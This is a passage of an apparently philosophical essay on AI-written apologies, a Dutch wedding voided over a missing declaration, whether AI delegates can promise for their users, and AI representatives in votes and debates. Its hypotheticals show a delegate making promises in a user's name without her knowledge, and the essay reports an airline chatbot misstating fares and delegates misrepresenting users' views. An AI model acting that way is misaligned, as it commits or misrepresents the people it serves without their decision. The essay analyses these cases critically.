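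Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, describes a second experiment seven months later, with 654 new participants and new messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. The results were the same. This time the researchers also asked how much mental effort Alex had made and how accurately the text reflected Alex's true feelings, and differences in these two answers fully accounted for the penalty. This agrees well with Claessens and colleagues' findings. But the answers are weaker evidence about causes than they seem, because participants who already disliked Alex may have rated Alex lower on everything.

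These experiments keep the text the same to isolate the effect of beliefs about its author. Measuring the quality of the text requires comparing different texts without revealing their sources. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* did this with compassionate replies. Participants rated the AI's replies 0.65 points higher than the human ones when they didn't know the source. Knowing the source reduced the difference to 0.27 points.

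An AI-written apology might do as well in a blind comparison, but people could still think less of the person who sends it. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a study of 1,100 professionals in which AI made managers' emails seem more professional, but managers who relied on it heavily for routine messages risked seeming less trustworthy. In the compassion study, participants rated the replies themselves, which did not come from a friend or manager they could think less of.

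Senders have an obvious reason not to disclose that they used AI. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, surveyed 547 people. Respondents thought it important to disclose AI use but trusted a message less when its writer had used AI. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports two studies led by Zoe Purcell that help to explain how people can hold both attitudes. In one, 477 British adults rated both open and secret use, and found open use more acceptable (3.41 against 2.72 out of 5). In the other, 765 American adults each rated only one of the two, and the difference was small and not significant (56.87 against 53.62 out of 100).

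Like the Americans, Kia has only one Jamie to judge. If Jamie tells her about using ChatGPT, Kia is unlikely to give much credit for the honesty, because she isn't comparing this Jamie with one who kept it secret. Doubt about who wrote a message can also slightly hurt people who write their own. Participants gave Alex a lower score when they knew only that the email could have been written by Alex or by AI than when they knew Alex had written it.

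### Real conversations

Most of this evidence comes from people who imagined receiving a message. Khadpe and colleagues' participants were paid $2 for a survey that took about ten minutes, and they had no friendship with John to save. If he had been a real friend, they might have been more hurt by how he wrote to them, or more willing to overlook it.

PsyPost's *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* describes two experiments from 2023 with live text conversations. In the first, pairs of people discussed a policy issue, and the researchers decided at random whether both, one or neither could use short replies suggested by AI. People formed better impressions of partners who used the suggestions, but worse impressions of partners they suspected of using them. Suspicion wasn't assigned at random, however, so some people may have suspected their partner because they already disliked them.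 The pairs were also discussing policy, so the experiment didn't test how people react to apologies written with AI.

Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. She was a real recipient of the vows, but someone who learned the same thing and found it funny would have had less reason to post. A more informative study would recruit people who had received an apology and later found out that AI wrote it, and follow them long enough to see whether they and the sender reconciled.

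### Did John apologise?

Readers would rate John lower whether his message was void in Austin's sense or was a valid apology that earned him less credit. His average warmth rating of 4.75 therefore doesn't show whether he has apologised.

Forgiveness is closer to what an apology is for. According to Zhu and Molnar's summary, Glikson and Asscher (2023) found that people were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI to write an apology, though the effect was smaller if the AI had only translated it or corrected the grammar. This doesn't show that an AI-written apology is void, because people often refuse to forgive even after a valid apology.

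Asking participants whether John still owes them an apology would reveal more. If his message was void, he still owes one. If it was valid but weak, he has already apologised and doesn't owe another. Researchers could also ask whether John must keep any promises he made in the message. A participant might well answer that he must keep them but still hasn't apologised properly, which would suggest that an outsourced message can succeed as a promise and fail as an apology.

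The survey answers would be opinions too, but opinions matter for part of the question. Austin required an accepted procedure, and a survey is a sensible way to find out what people accept. If nearly everyone in John's town treated AI-written apologies as apologies, it would be odd for a philosopher to tell them that they had no such procedure. But they could all be wrong about whether John is sorry and whether he has decided what he is sorry for.

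Zhu and Molnar's results show how much recipients' impressions of an apology can differ from what the sender did. If two people each paste an apology from ChatGPT without thinking about it, and only one admits this, recipients will probably think well of the one who kept quiet, even though both did the same thing. If recipients' impressions decided whether an apology had taken place, the person who confessed would have undone an apology by telling the truth about it.

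PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people imagined using AI to write love letters, birthday cards and notes of appreciation, and felt guiltier than if they had written the messages themselves. Their guilt doesn't show that anything was wrong with the messages, because people can feel guilty about passing off someone else's words as their own even when the birthday wishes are good.

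### Will people stop minding?

There are some signs that people might become more accepting of AI in communication as they use it more. In Purcell's studies, people who were more familiar with AI found this use more acceptable. The Conversation's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* reports that Zhu and Molnar's frequent AI users penalised disclosed AI use slightly less than other participants did. But people who like these tools are more likely to use them, so neither result shows that using AI makes people more accepting of it. Purcell's data are also from 2021 and 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot.

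Other findings suggest that the objection will last. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants didn't oppose using AI, but that most of those who did would keep their view even if it proved beneficial. The dislike of AI-written fiction also seems persistent. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which 3,590 participants gave lower ratings to writing they believed was a computer's, even when told to judge it on coherence and logic. The worry also predates the technology, as Collins points out, since a character in Shaw's 1898 play *Candida* jokes about a device that produces love letters and then wonders whether they would mean anything.

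Whether the penalty shrinks as more people use AI probably depends on which of the two explanations Khadpe and colleagues compared is closer to the truth. If readers think worse of John because they assume that only lazy or uncaring people use AI, the penalty should shrink as thoughtful people start using it too. If they think worse of him because his message is weak evidence that he is sorry, wider use won't help him, because ChatGPT will still write the same apology for someone who isn't sorry.

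In that second case, people might come to doubt unlabelled apologies as well. The gap between labelled and unlabelled messages would then close because people trusted the unlabelled ones less, and a researcher who looked only at the gap could conclude that people no longer minded. Zhu and Molnar's standardised scores can't be used to detect such a change because they only compare groups within the same experiment. To detect it, researchers would have to show the same messages to new participants every year and publish the raw ratings.

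It would also help to track practical tasks alongside personal ones. If people dislike outsourcing mainly because it is new, they should get used to AI-written vows about as readily as AI-written recipes. A quicker test would be to tell some participants that nearly everyone in John's town uses AI to apologise. If his warmth rating then recovered most of the point it had lost, participants had probably been penalising him for doing something unusual.

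## A Dutch wedding without its legal declaration, and promises made by AI agents

A wedding can fail in law because of something the vows leave out. On 19 April 2025 a couple held a wedding in the Dutch city of Zwolle, with a friend as registrar for one day because they wanted it to be relaxed. On 5 January 2026 the District Court of Overijssel held that they had never married. The court found that the friend had used ChatGPT to write the speech, according to *オランダ判例速報* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Buren that translates the ruling into Japanese.

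*Netherlands court voids couple's marriage over ChatGPT vows* (So, 2026) quotes the speech in English. The friend asked the man whether he promised to stand by the woman "today, tomorrow, and all the days to come". He asked the woman whether she chose the man again that day, to keep supporting and teasing each other "even when life gets tough", but didn't ask her to promise anything. Both said "I do" (*Dutch couple's marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech*, Arab News, 2026), and the friend declared them husband and wife.

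Article 1:67 of the *Dutch Civil Code* (2013) requires each of the two to declare, before the registrar and witnesses, that they take the other as their spouse and will faithfully carry out every legal duty of marriage. The registrar then declares them married. The couple's own statement creates the marriage, so the friend's announcement could not make up for its absence. Other words with the same meaning might have been enough, since the court considered whether the couple's answers amounted to the required declaration. It found too little in them to support that.

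The public prosecutor had asked the court to strike the marriage certificate from the register, and Zwolle's registrar agreed. The couple admitted they hadn't made the declaration but said this wasn't their fault, because a city registrar had attended and raised no objection. According to NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), a guest had asked that registrar whether the couple should repeat the "I do" when they cut the cake, and the registrar said it was fine. The city changed its mind about three months later, after an official listened to a recording. The couple asked to keep 19 April as their wedding date. The court said it understood why the date mattered to them but could not disregard the law, and it ordered the registrar to strike the certificate. The couple have since married again.

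The court found that there had never been a marriage, though several newspapers wrote that it had annulled one. In Austin's terms, the ceremony misfired because the couple left out part of the procedure, which violated a B condition. They met all his Γ conditions, since they had the right intentions and meant to live accordingly.

The couple deny that ChatGPT wrote the speech. They told a Dutch broadcaster that their friend wrote it himself and only asked ChatGPT whether it was legally valid. They didn't say what it answered. If they are right, ChatGPT acted more as a legal adviser than a speechwriter, but the reason for the ruling stays the same, because Article 1:67 doesn't address who writes the words. Whether ChatGPT or the friend wrote the speech, the marriage depended on the speech including the declaration and the couple saying yes to it. The case therefore shows only that a text can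 lack something the law requires. The couple made the decision and spoke for themselves, which Dutch law requires them to do in person, with rare exceptions.

The man did make a promise in April, even though he didn't get married. He said yes when his friend asked whether he promised to stand by her, and he presumably owed her that both before and after the second wedding. Roman lawyers once required a set exchange for a binding spoken promise ("Do you promise? I promise"), but promises between friends and partners need no set wording today, and sometimes a nod is enough. A promise to a friend could therefore hardly fail because words were missing, as the wedding in Zwolle did. When an AI delegate makes a promise, the wording may be complete even though the principal hasn't decided anything.

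### How a promise creates a duty

David Hume thought it mysterious that people could create duties for themselves just by saying so. He compared promising to transubstantiation, in which a form of words and an intention are supposed to entirely change the nature of a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the passage.

Many philosophers now accept that promising is a normative power, meaning an ability to change what someone must do by an act intended to change it. They explain why people have this power by pointing to its value. Joseph Raz thinks promising gives us more control over our lives because it lets us commit ourselves to others, which makes cooperation and trust possible. David Owens puts more weight on the person who receives the promise. If you promise me a lift home, I have the authority to require you to drive me. Owens thinks people often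 want this authority for its own sake, as well as wanting to know how they will get home.

Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, objects that people often promise without intending to create a duty. In her example, she borrows her brother's baseball glove and promises to look after it to put his mind at ease. She can see that the promise will oblige her, but that isn't her aim. Her theory derives the duty in three steps from the state of mind that a promise expresses.

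First, a promise expresses a resolution, an intention that is especially resistant to revision. An ordinary intention is too weak. Someone who says, "I promise to be at your show, and I do intend to go, but I may change my mind if I get a better offer," may be honestly reporting an intention but isn't making a promise. The resolution is also conditional on the other person's acceptance, since nobody can make a promise to someone who refuses it.

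Liberman argues that resolutions commit people. Someone who always eats pizza resolves to have Thai food for lunch because she wants to broaden her tastes, then has pizza again because it is easier. Pizza is a reasonable lunch, but she has undermined her own plan, which is only a failure of rationality. Liberman thinks breaking a resolution becomes a moral failure, and wrongs a particular person, when the resolution depended on that person's acceptance, because the speaker has given that person control over the plan.

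The last step covers insincere promises. Anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind has to act as that state requires, whether or not they are in it. Listeners can't read minds, so it would be unfair to make them work out which promises are sincere. Liberman says she can't fully defend this step, but points out that other speech acts seem to work the same way. A student who apologises for using his phone in class, only to protect his grade, has still committed himself to putting it away.

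### "I promise I'll be at your recital"

Suppose Marek, who plays the cello, writes to Ines on Monday to ask whether she will come to his recital on Saturday. Her delegate sees that she is free that evening and correctly predicts that she would say yes if she read his message. Without her knowledge, it replies in her name, "I promise I'll be at your recital."

On the normative power view, Ines has not promised, because she has not communicated an intention to bind herself. Liberman would agree, since she holds that people can't make a promise without recognising that they are making one. Scanlon bases the duty to keep a promise on the expectations it creates, and he requires the promisor to have led the other person to expect something "voluntarily and intentionally". These theories disagree about many difficult cases, but all three imply that Ines did not make this promise.

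The delegate correctly predicted that Ines would resolve to go if she read the message, but that doesn't mean she has resolved to go. Liberman compares two people who have equally good reasons to try Thai food and care equally about doing so, but only one of them resolves to. If they both have pizza instead, only the one who resolved has gone wrong. Until Ines reads the message, she is like the person who has made no resolution, however certain it is that she would make one.

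In Liberman's third step, a liar is bound by words expressing a resolution that he lacks, and the message to Marek also expresses a resolution that Ines lacks. The liar chose to say the words, and Ines didn't. But Liberman binds the liar because listeners can't read minds, and that reason also applies to Marek, since the message looks the same to him as one from Ines. If only fairness to the listener mattered, she would be bound too. She isn't, because binding her would be unfair to her, so what Marek is entitled to believe can't by itself determine what Ines owes him.

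#### If she never knew

Suppose Ines goes to the cinema on Saturday and finds the messages on Sunday. She has broken no promise, though she would have broken one, perhaps with an excuse, if she had promised and then forgotten. She may still have something to apologise for, because she gave software access to her account and let it write "I promise" to her friends. If Marek kept a ticket for her that he could have sold, she ought to pay for it.

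Her position is different if she finds the messages on Thursday, because she then knows that Marek is expecting her and has to go or tell him promptly that she won't. Liberman gives a similar case about an elderly neighbour's lawn. If you only tell him that you have resolved to mow it, you owe him either the mowing or a warning that you have changed your mind. If you say that you will mow it as long as he accepts, and he does, a warning no longer seems enough. On Thursday Ines owes Marek only what you owe the neighbour in the first case. If another friend has just invited her to the lake for the weekend, she can write back that her assistant answered for her and that she can't come. If she had promised, she would have needed Marek to let her off.

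For a recital this difference may not matter much. Liberman thinks the act of promising creates only a fairly weak duty by itself. Her example is a passenger stuck on a delayed plane who promises a stranger in the next seat to write the airline a bad review. He ought to write it, but not doing so wouldn't be a great wrong. Promises to friends and family weigh more because breaking them also disappoints people and damages relationships. Marek is looking forward to seeing Ines, and they are friends, so she has most of her reasons to go even without a promise, and in the ordinary case she should go.

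The missing promise matters more when a great deal is at stake. Suppose Marek, who is ill, asks Ines whether she would bring up his daughter if he died, and her AI delegate answers, "I promise." Even if the delegate predicted her answer perfectly, it would be very strange to tell Ines, when she reads the exchange after his death, that she has already given her word.

#### If she gave permission

Ines might instead have told the delegate, "If a friend is performing and I'm free, promise them I'll come." Her decision then covers the recital, and she knows the delegate will make promises in her name. She may not have heard of this recital, but that doesn't seem to matter, since someone who offers a reward for finding her dog owes it to the finder even if they have never met. The delegate has supplied only the name and the date, so it is close to a messenger, and Ines has plausibly promised.

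"Handle my messages" is much less specific. Human agents often have to interpret instructions like this, and the law gives them implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require, as Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law*. An agent who has to send a document overnight may pick the courier if the principal didn't name one. By the same reasoning, a delegate that handles messages could confirm the time of a lunch, but it would be hard to claim that the job required it to make promises.

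The most difficult permission is explicit but very broad, such as "Make whatever promises you think I would make." It covers the recital, but Ines has made no decision about Marek, concerts or Saturdays. A defender of normative powers might say that she has lent the delegate her power to bind herself, so the promise is as complete as one she made herself. Raz's explanation of the power partly supports this, since being able to appoint someone to make commitments would give her more control over her life, as a power of attorney can.

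Liberman doesn't discuss delegates, but her theory suggests a different description, which seems more accurate. Ines has knowingly endorsed messages that express resolutions, so she might be bound by them. But she has not made the resolution that this message expresses, and in that respect she resembles someone who promises insincerely, although she never meant to deceive anyone. Marek would have a right to her attendance, which is what Owens thinks people want from promises. But he would be wrong to believe, as the message led him to, that Ines had made up her mind to come even if something better turned up.

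#### If she ratified it

American agency law generally treats an agent's unauthorised deal as authorised from the start if the principal ratifies it, meaning that they approve it knowing the material facts. An employer who likes the van that an employee ordered without permission can therefore approve the order and keep the price agreed on the day it was placed.

If Ines reads the delegate's message on Thursday, decides to go to the recital and tells Marek, she is surely committed from then on. It is less clear that she was committed from Monday. The difference usually doesn't matter, but suppose that on Wednesday, before she saw the message, she accepted an invitation to dinner on Saturday. She did nothing wrong by accepting, and nothing she decides on Thursday can change that. Her approval therefore can't commit her from Monday, because she would then have accepted the dinner on an evening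 she already owed to Marek. If she has to choose between the two on Thursday, the dinner is the only one she has already agreed to.

A recipient's acceptance of a promise can raise a similar question. Hallie Liberto, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argues that acceptance has a "backward reach", because the recipient may accept a promise after the duty to keep it has begun. But the promisor has already done her part by then, and the late acceptance imposes nothing new on her. If Ines's approval worked in the same way, it would impose a duty on her for days when she couldn't have known about it. It is simpler to say that she makes a new promise on Thursday using the old words.

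This also explains why she can't make the promise hers on Sunday, after missing the recital. She could tell Marek that she regards it as hers and is sorry for breaking it. That would be generous, but it would misrepresent what happened that week, because she never gave her word. She can still take responsibility for what her delegate did.

Ratification can be implicit. If she has read the messages and Marek tells her in the street on Friday how glad he is that she is coming, she promises then and there by answering, "Wouldn't miss it." If she only smiles, he may reasonably take that for a yes, and she knows it. The law also allows people to ratify by conduct.

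### Contracts that no person has read

A court dealing with a purchase doesn't have to ask whether the buyer had resolved to do anything. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets two parties' "electronic agents" (programs that act without a person reviewing each step) form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that nobody can deny a contract legal effect just because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

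These statutes use the word "agent" more loosely than agency law does. Riedl and Desai stress that a legal agent is someone who has agreed to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software can't agree to anything or fear a penalty. This difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a principal authorises an agent to spend up to $100 on delivery, and the agent spends $150. If this exceeded the agent's authority, the agent has to pay the extra $50. A program has no money of its own, so the loss falls on its user, the seller or the company that supplied it.

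Such losses do occur. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees, and an airline chatbot that offered a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline, Air Canada, to compensate the passenger for negligent misrepresentation, which means that the airline had carelessly given him false information. The tribunal did not need to find that anyone had promised him a discount.

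Sellers need rules like these because they can't trade with software if buyers can disown its purchases whenever they regret them. For a purchase, it hardly matters whether the buyer really decided, because the shop wants $31.43 and the money is worth the same either way. Ines can't settle with Marek by paying him, because money isn't what he wanted. If he sued her for missing the recital, he would almost certainly lose, since common-law courts generally don't enforce a promise given for nothing in return.

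People can therefore be legally bound without having promised. They can also promise without being legally bound to do what they promised, as the same part of the Dutch code as the missing declaration shows. Under Article 1:49, a promise to marry gives no right to enforce the marriage. At most, it gives a right to compensation for certain financial losses, and only once the couple have given formal notice. Someone who breaks off an engagement has still broken a promise, perhaps the most serious one they ever made.

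The difference is clearest when Marek has a delegate too. His delegate sends the invitation, Ines's promises that she will come, and his replies that he is delighted. If the delegates had instead agreed on the sale of a used cello at a set price, American law could find a contract, even though Ines and Marek were both asleep. But the exchange doesn't seem to create a promise between friends until one of them reads it. Parents can accept promises on behalf of their small children because they are already responsible for them, but nobody is responsible for Marek in that way. If both delegates later deleted the messages and neither friend ever learned of them, it would be absurd to say that Ines had let Marek down by not coming on Saturday.

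Telling Marek that an agent is involved would help him more than any rule about authority. Agency law has long dealt with agents who hide the person they are acting for, because the other party may care who that person is. Marek's case is different because he knows who that person is but doesn't know that an agent is acting for them.

### Who has given their word?

Courts can assign a contract to Ines or to an airline because someone has to bear the loss. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that when a chatbot makes a promise in conversation, there may be nobody we can assign it to.

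Löhr is arguing against philosophers who treat chatbots as proxy speakers, which only convey promises made by a person or company. He accepts this view for shopping. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes them chocolate. But he imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that controls the household's devices, keeps its owner company and goes on learning from them for a year or more. It promises to buy a new product as soon as the product goes on sale, but doesn't. Amazon did not control or foresee that promise. Its technicians examine the device and find nothing wrong, because a learning device is expected to make mistakes at first. Amazon owed its customer a working product and supplied one, but it never committed to making this purchase.

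If the promise isn't Amazon's, and a machine can't be accountable for one, then nobody owes the customer anything. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. It differs from the gap that philosophers have discussed for self-driving cars, because a promise creates a duty to one particular person. He thinks we must either say that chatbots don't really promise or assert anything, which leaves us with no language for what they do, or broaden our idea of responsibility to cover them. He prefers the second option.

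Löhr makes the first option sound worse than it is. Drivers can say that the fuel gauge tells them the tank is half full while knowing that it has no obligations to them. A conversation with a chatbot is more complicated, since the user can object and the chatbot can reply with reasons, but there may be intermediate descriptions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", which have only some of the features of assertions. A similar category might suit Alexa's promises and let us describe them without assigning responsibility to anyone who doesn't have it.

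The "I" in Alexa's promise also refers to Alexa, whereas the "I" in "I promise I'll be at your recital" refers to Ines, so treating the software as a proxy is much more natural in her case. But Löhr's reason for releasing Amazon, that it neither controlled nor foresaw the particular promise, seems to apply to Ines as well. If it is a good reason, she would not be bound even by promises she had allowed her delegate to make.

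A human secretary is a useful test because secretaries have always spoken for other people, and nobody can fully control or predict what they will say. Suppose an architect's secretary tells a client, "You have her word that the drawings will be ready on Friday." If the architect asked the secretary to say so, the secretary is a messenger and the promise is the architect's. An essay from the Theopolis Institute gives an older example, in which a secretary drafts a bishop's letter. The letter still binds the bishop, who, like the architect, has made the decision.

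Now suppose the architect has told the secretary to agree deadlines with clients as seems best, and doesn't know about this one. She is still bound by it, even if she hadn't foreseen the promise or the secretary was new and still learning the job. If anything, a client would think she should have waited before giving a beginner so much freedom. She is committed because she authorised someone to make promises of this kind, and her control over each sentence has little to do with it. Löhr's argument therefore doesn't release Ines from promises within a permission she really gave. It may not release Amazon either, if Amazon sells a device for making purchases and lets it tell customers that it promises to make them.

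The argument is much stronger when there was no permission. If the architect never allowed the secretary to agree deadlines, the architect hasn't given her word, but the client can still complain to the secretary, who claimed an authority she didn't have. The secretary can apologise, explain herself to both of them and plead with the architect to finish the drawings, and in many legal systems she may have to compensate the client. When Ines's delegate promises without permission, nobody is in the secretary's position. The company that supplied it might refund the subscription or pay for Marek's unsold ticket, but it can't be sorry to have misled him about his friend. Löhr's gap is real here, but it is narrower than he suggests, and Ines can close it herself by deciding to go.

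The delegate could also have avoided the gap. A good secretary who isn't sure of her authority says that the architect is probably free on Friday and that she will ask, rather than giving her employer's word. Ines's delegate could have told Marek that it was her assistant, that she had nothing planned for Saturday, and that it expected she would want to come but would check with her. Its prediction was correct, so Ines would have said yes as soon as she looked at her phone.

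## Votes and opinions given by AI representatives

If Ines comes to Marek's recital, he will care whether she made that decision herself, but the officials who count her ballot in an election won't care who decided how to mark it. They can't tell, because ballots are secret and every vote counts the same. If a vote is only a contribution to a total, an AI delegate that marks the ballot as Ines would have marked it does everything she could have done by voting herself.

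*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. This would allow a return to direct democracy, in which citizens vote on laws themselves. People with jobs don't have time to study every law their country passes, but an AI agent could do it for them. Election law in most countries would currently forbid such a delegate.

The proposal addresses a real weakness of elections. As AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* points out, voters send their representatives only coarse signals. Campaigns focus on a few issues, such as immigration or taxes, and the winners decide the rest. If Ines likes one party's plans for housing and another's for schools, she has to choose between the parties, whereas a delegate could vote on each issue separately. It is also fairer to compare the delegate with her member of parliament, who votes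 on bills now and probably doesn't know who she is, than with an Ines who reads every bill.

A vote cast by Ines's AI delegate would count as hers, whereas her member of parliament's vote is the member's own. If the member votes for a bill, nobody says that Ines voted for it, and she can complain about the vote and help to remove the member at the next election.

### How well software predicts political choices

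The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models trained on data from half of the volunteers predicted the choices of the other half from their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% correctly and GPT-3.5 predicted 70.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

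A tougher comparison than guessing is a simple rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that wasn't his, the rule was right 71% of the time and LLaMA-2 about 86%. The rule can't predict choices between two proposals from the same programme, but the models predicted 65% to 77% of those correctly, so they had evidently learned something about people's preferences beyond party loyalty.

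Although the thesis is recent, this chapter reprints a 2024 paper whose models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. The models also had no record of the participants' earlier choices, so they predicted what someone of that age, education and outlook would prefer. A delegate with years of Ines's messages would have more information about her. Park and colleagues' simulations, which used long interviews, came fairly close to reproducing people's survey answers as consistently as the people themselves did, but answering a survey is different from voting on a bill. Neither study measured how often a personal delegate would cast the right vote.

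Delegates' errors do far more damage to a vote when they lean one way than when they cancel out, and a figure for average accuracy doesn't show the difference. Suppose 52% of a large electorate favours a proposal. If every delegate has a 25% chance of getting its principal wrong, whichever side the principal is on, about 51% of the votes will be in favour and the proposal will pass. If the delegates are right about every opponent but wrong about one supporter in ten, only 46.8% will be in favour and it will fail, even though these delegates are right about 95% of people and the first set about only 75%. The models in the thesis also erred unevenly, predicting the choices of liberals better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of graduates better than those of people without degrees.

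### Bringing about the same outcome

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define a good representative more exactly, in terms of the outcome of the group's discussion. They think requiring an AI to say exactly what the person would have said is too strict, since much of the wording doesn't affect what the group decides. Comparing isolated remarks can also be too lax, because small discrepancies may grow as a discussion continues.

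Let π* describe how the members of a group really behave, and let π̃ describe the same group when AI representatives replace some or all of them. A decision mechanism τ, such as a voting rule, turns behaviour into an outcome, and a function Q scores how good that outcome is for each member. The representatives are faithful if π̃ and π* give the same expected scores for every τ and Q under consideration. The largest difference in expected scores across these choices of τ and Q measures how far the representatives fall short.

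The researchers tested this on records of British participants who had looked for common ground on divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms, then replaced either one person's criticism or everyone's with the models' versions. With the trained models, the members' estimated approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. However, another model produced these estimates, and Jarrett and colleagues say human judgments would be better.

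When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, a separate AI judge found that the choice of model to write the replacement made little difference, even if the model was small and had no special training. The researchers suggest that the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms. But if a procedure gives little weight to one person's views, almost anything can replace them without changing the outcome.

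A single vote is especially unlikely to decide a large election. Suppose 10,000 other people vote in Ines's town, each with an independent 52% chance of voting yes. Her vote decides the result only if they split exactly 5,000 to 5,000, which has a probability of about three in a million. Even a delegate that always voted against her wishes would almost certainly produce the same result as she would.

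Jarrett and colleagues' definition can expose this delegate if one of the mechanisms considered lets Ines's vote alone decide the outcome. That test would also expose a system that swapped her vote with Marek's, which no ordinary count could detect. But a delegate that marked every ballot exactly as she would have would pass all such tests, and Ines might not know that there had been an election. The definition compares outcomes, so it doesn't measure whether she decided anything. Jarrett and colleagues don't suggest that it does. They built their representatives to simulate group decisions, and write that they are not advocating them as "substitutes for human accountability in decision-making".

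### Agents that deliberate while their users are away

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents take part in debates for absent users. An agent first interviews its user and saves what seems worth keeping in its memory, a text document that the user can edit. At intervals set by the user, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It writes a short opinion for the user, may propose a statement for the whole group to accept, and then ranks all the proposed statements. The user need not know that the debate exists. Users can also send their agent to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

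The site chooses a winner by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by counting how many agents rank each above the other. A statement can beat another directly or through a chain, as when A beats B and B beats C, and a chain is as strong as its weakest win. The winning statement has a chain to each rival that is at least as strong as any chain from that rival back to it. When somebody's agent adds a statement, the site puts it in the middle of all the existing rankings until the other agents next look at it, so Ines's ranking could for a while include a preference that neither she nor her agent had formed.

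By May 2026 the site had held 140 debates, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each debate. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. Agents that users ran on other software presumably used more varied models, but they scored 0.747.

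Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the model's view of a topic instead of the user's, much as digital twins tend to reflect the average person. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from memory, and people who choose to do an interview may have more unusual views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree with each other.

Users can correct anything their agents write, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Leaving an opinion unchanged doesn't count as approving it if the user never read it, so most of what the agents wrote may have had nobody's approval. Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it writes afterward, so users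 have to find and fix its earlier opinions one by one.

The researchers compared the site's method with nine other ways of producing a joint statement. Across ten debates, the site's winning statements fitted the participants' views best, but they were vague. Two judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Both judges were language models that worked from the agents' profiles and opinions, so someone would still need to ask the users whether the statements represented them.

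### What else a vote can be

Most people who vote in a large election could work out that their ballot won't decide it. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued from this that people vote largely to express support for something, much as fans cheer at a match without expecting their shouts to win it.

Suppose Ines's town votes on building a homeless shelter that would cost her £1,000 in taxes. If the decision were hers alone, she would keep the money. But she likes to stand up for people without homes, so voting yes would give her satisfaction worth £1 to her. Her vote has a three in a million chance of deciding the result, so voting yes costs her less than a penny on average. She therefore votes yes, and her voting record makes her look like a consistent supporter of shelters.

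A delegate that copies Ines's voting record makes the same mistake as Sen's host, who seats his guest in the plain chair because she always chooses it. It votes for the shelter, but Ines hasn't stood up for anyone. A delegate that looked after her finances would vote no, contradicting every ballot she has cast. The choice between the two matters little while only one person has a delegate, but if everyone in town had one, it could determine whether the shelter gets built.

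Ines might tell her delegate always to vote for shelters. She could be proud of that decision, but it would express her support only once, when she gave the instruction. Similarly, a fan who pays someone to sit in her seat and shout has helped fill the stadium without cheering. Voting in person can also have symbolic value, for instance to someone whose grandparents were not allowed to vote.

#### Consenting to the result

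Citizens have to live under decisions they voted against, and some philosophers think that taking part in a fair vote gives them a reason to accept the result. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) asks whether a government could follow an AI's inference about what the population wants instead of holding a vote. The question is modelled on Isaac Asimov's *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern.

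They object that people can't give informed consent to rules they don't understand. The same preferences can produce different winners under different rules. In their example, four voters rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, a wins. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, b wins by nine points to eight. Neither result is the true will of the seven voters, so they need to know which rule applies. Nobody can check that a language model treats people equally when it reads everyone's opinions and announces a decision, the way anyone can with a count of votes.

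This objection is weaker against Lavi's proposal, which could keep an ordinary public count. Ines could see that a bill had passed by 5,210 votes to 4,790, but not why her delegate had voted for it. Revel and Pénigaud's demand for equal control applies better to the proposal. If delegates misread conservatives more often than they misread liberals, conservatives have less control over their votes than liberals do, even though each person has one vote.

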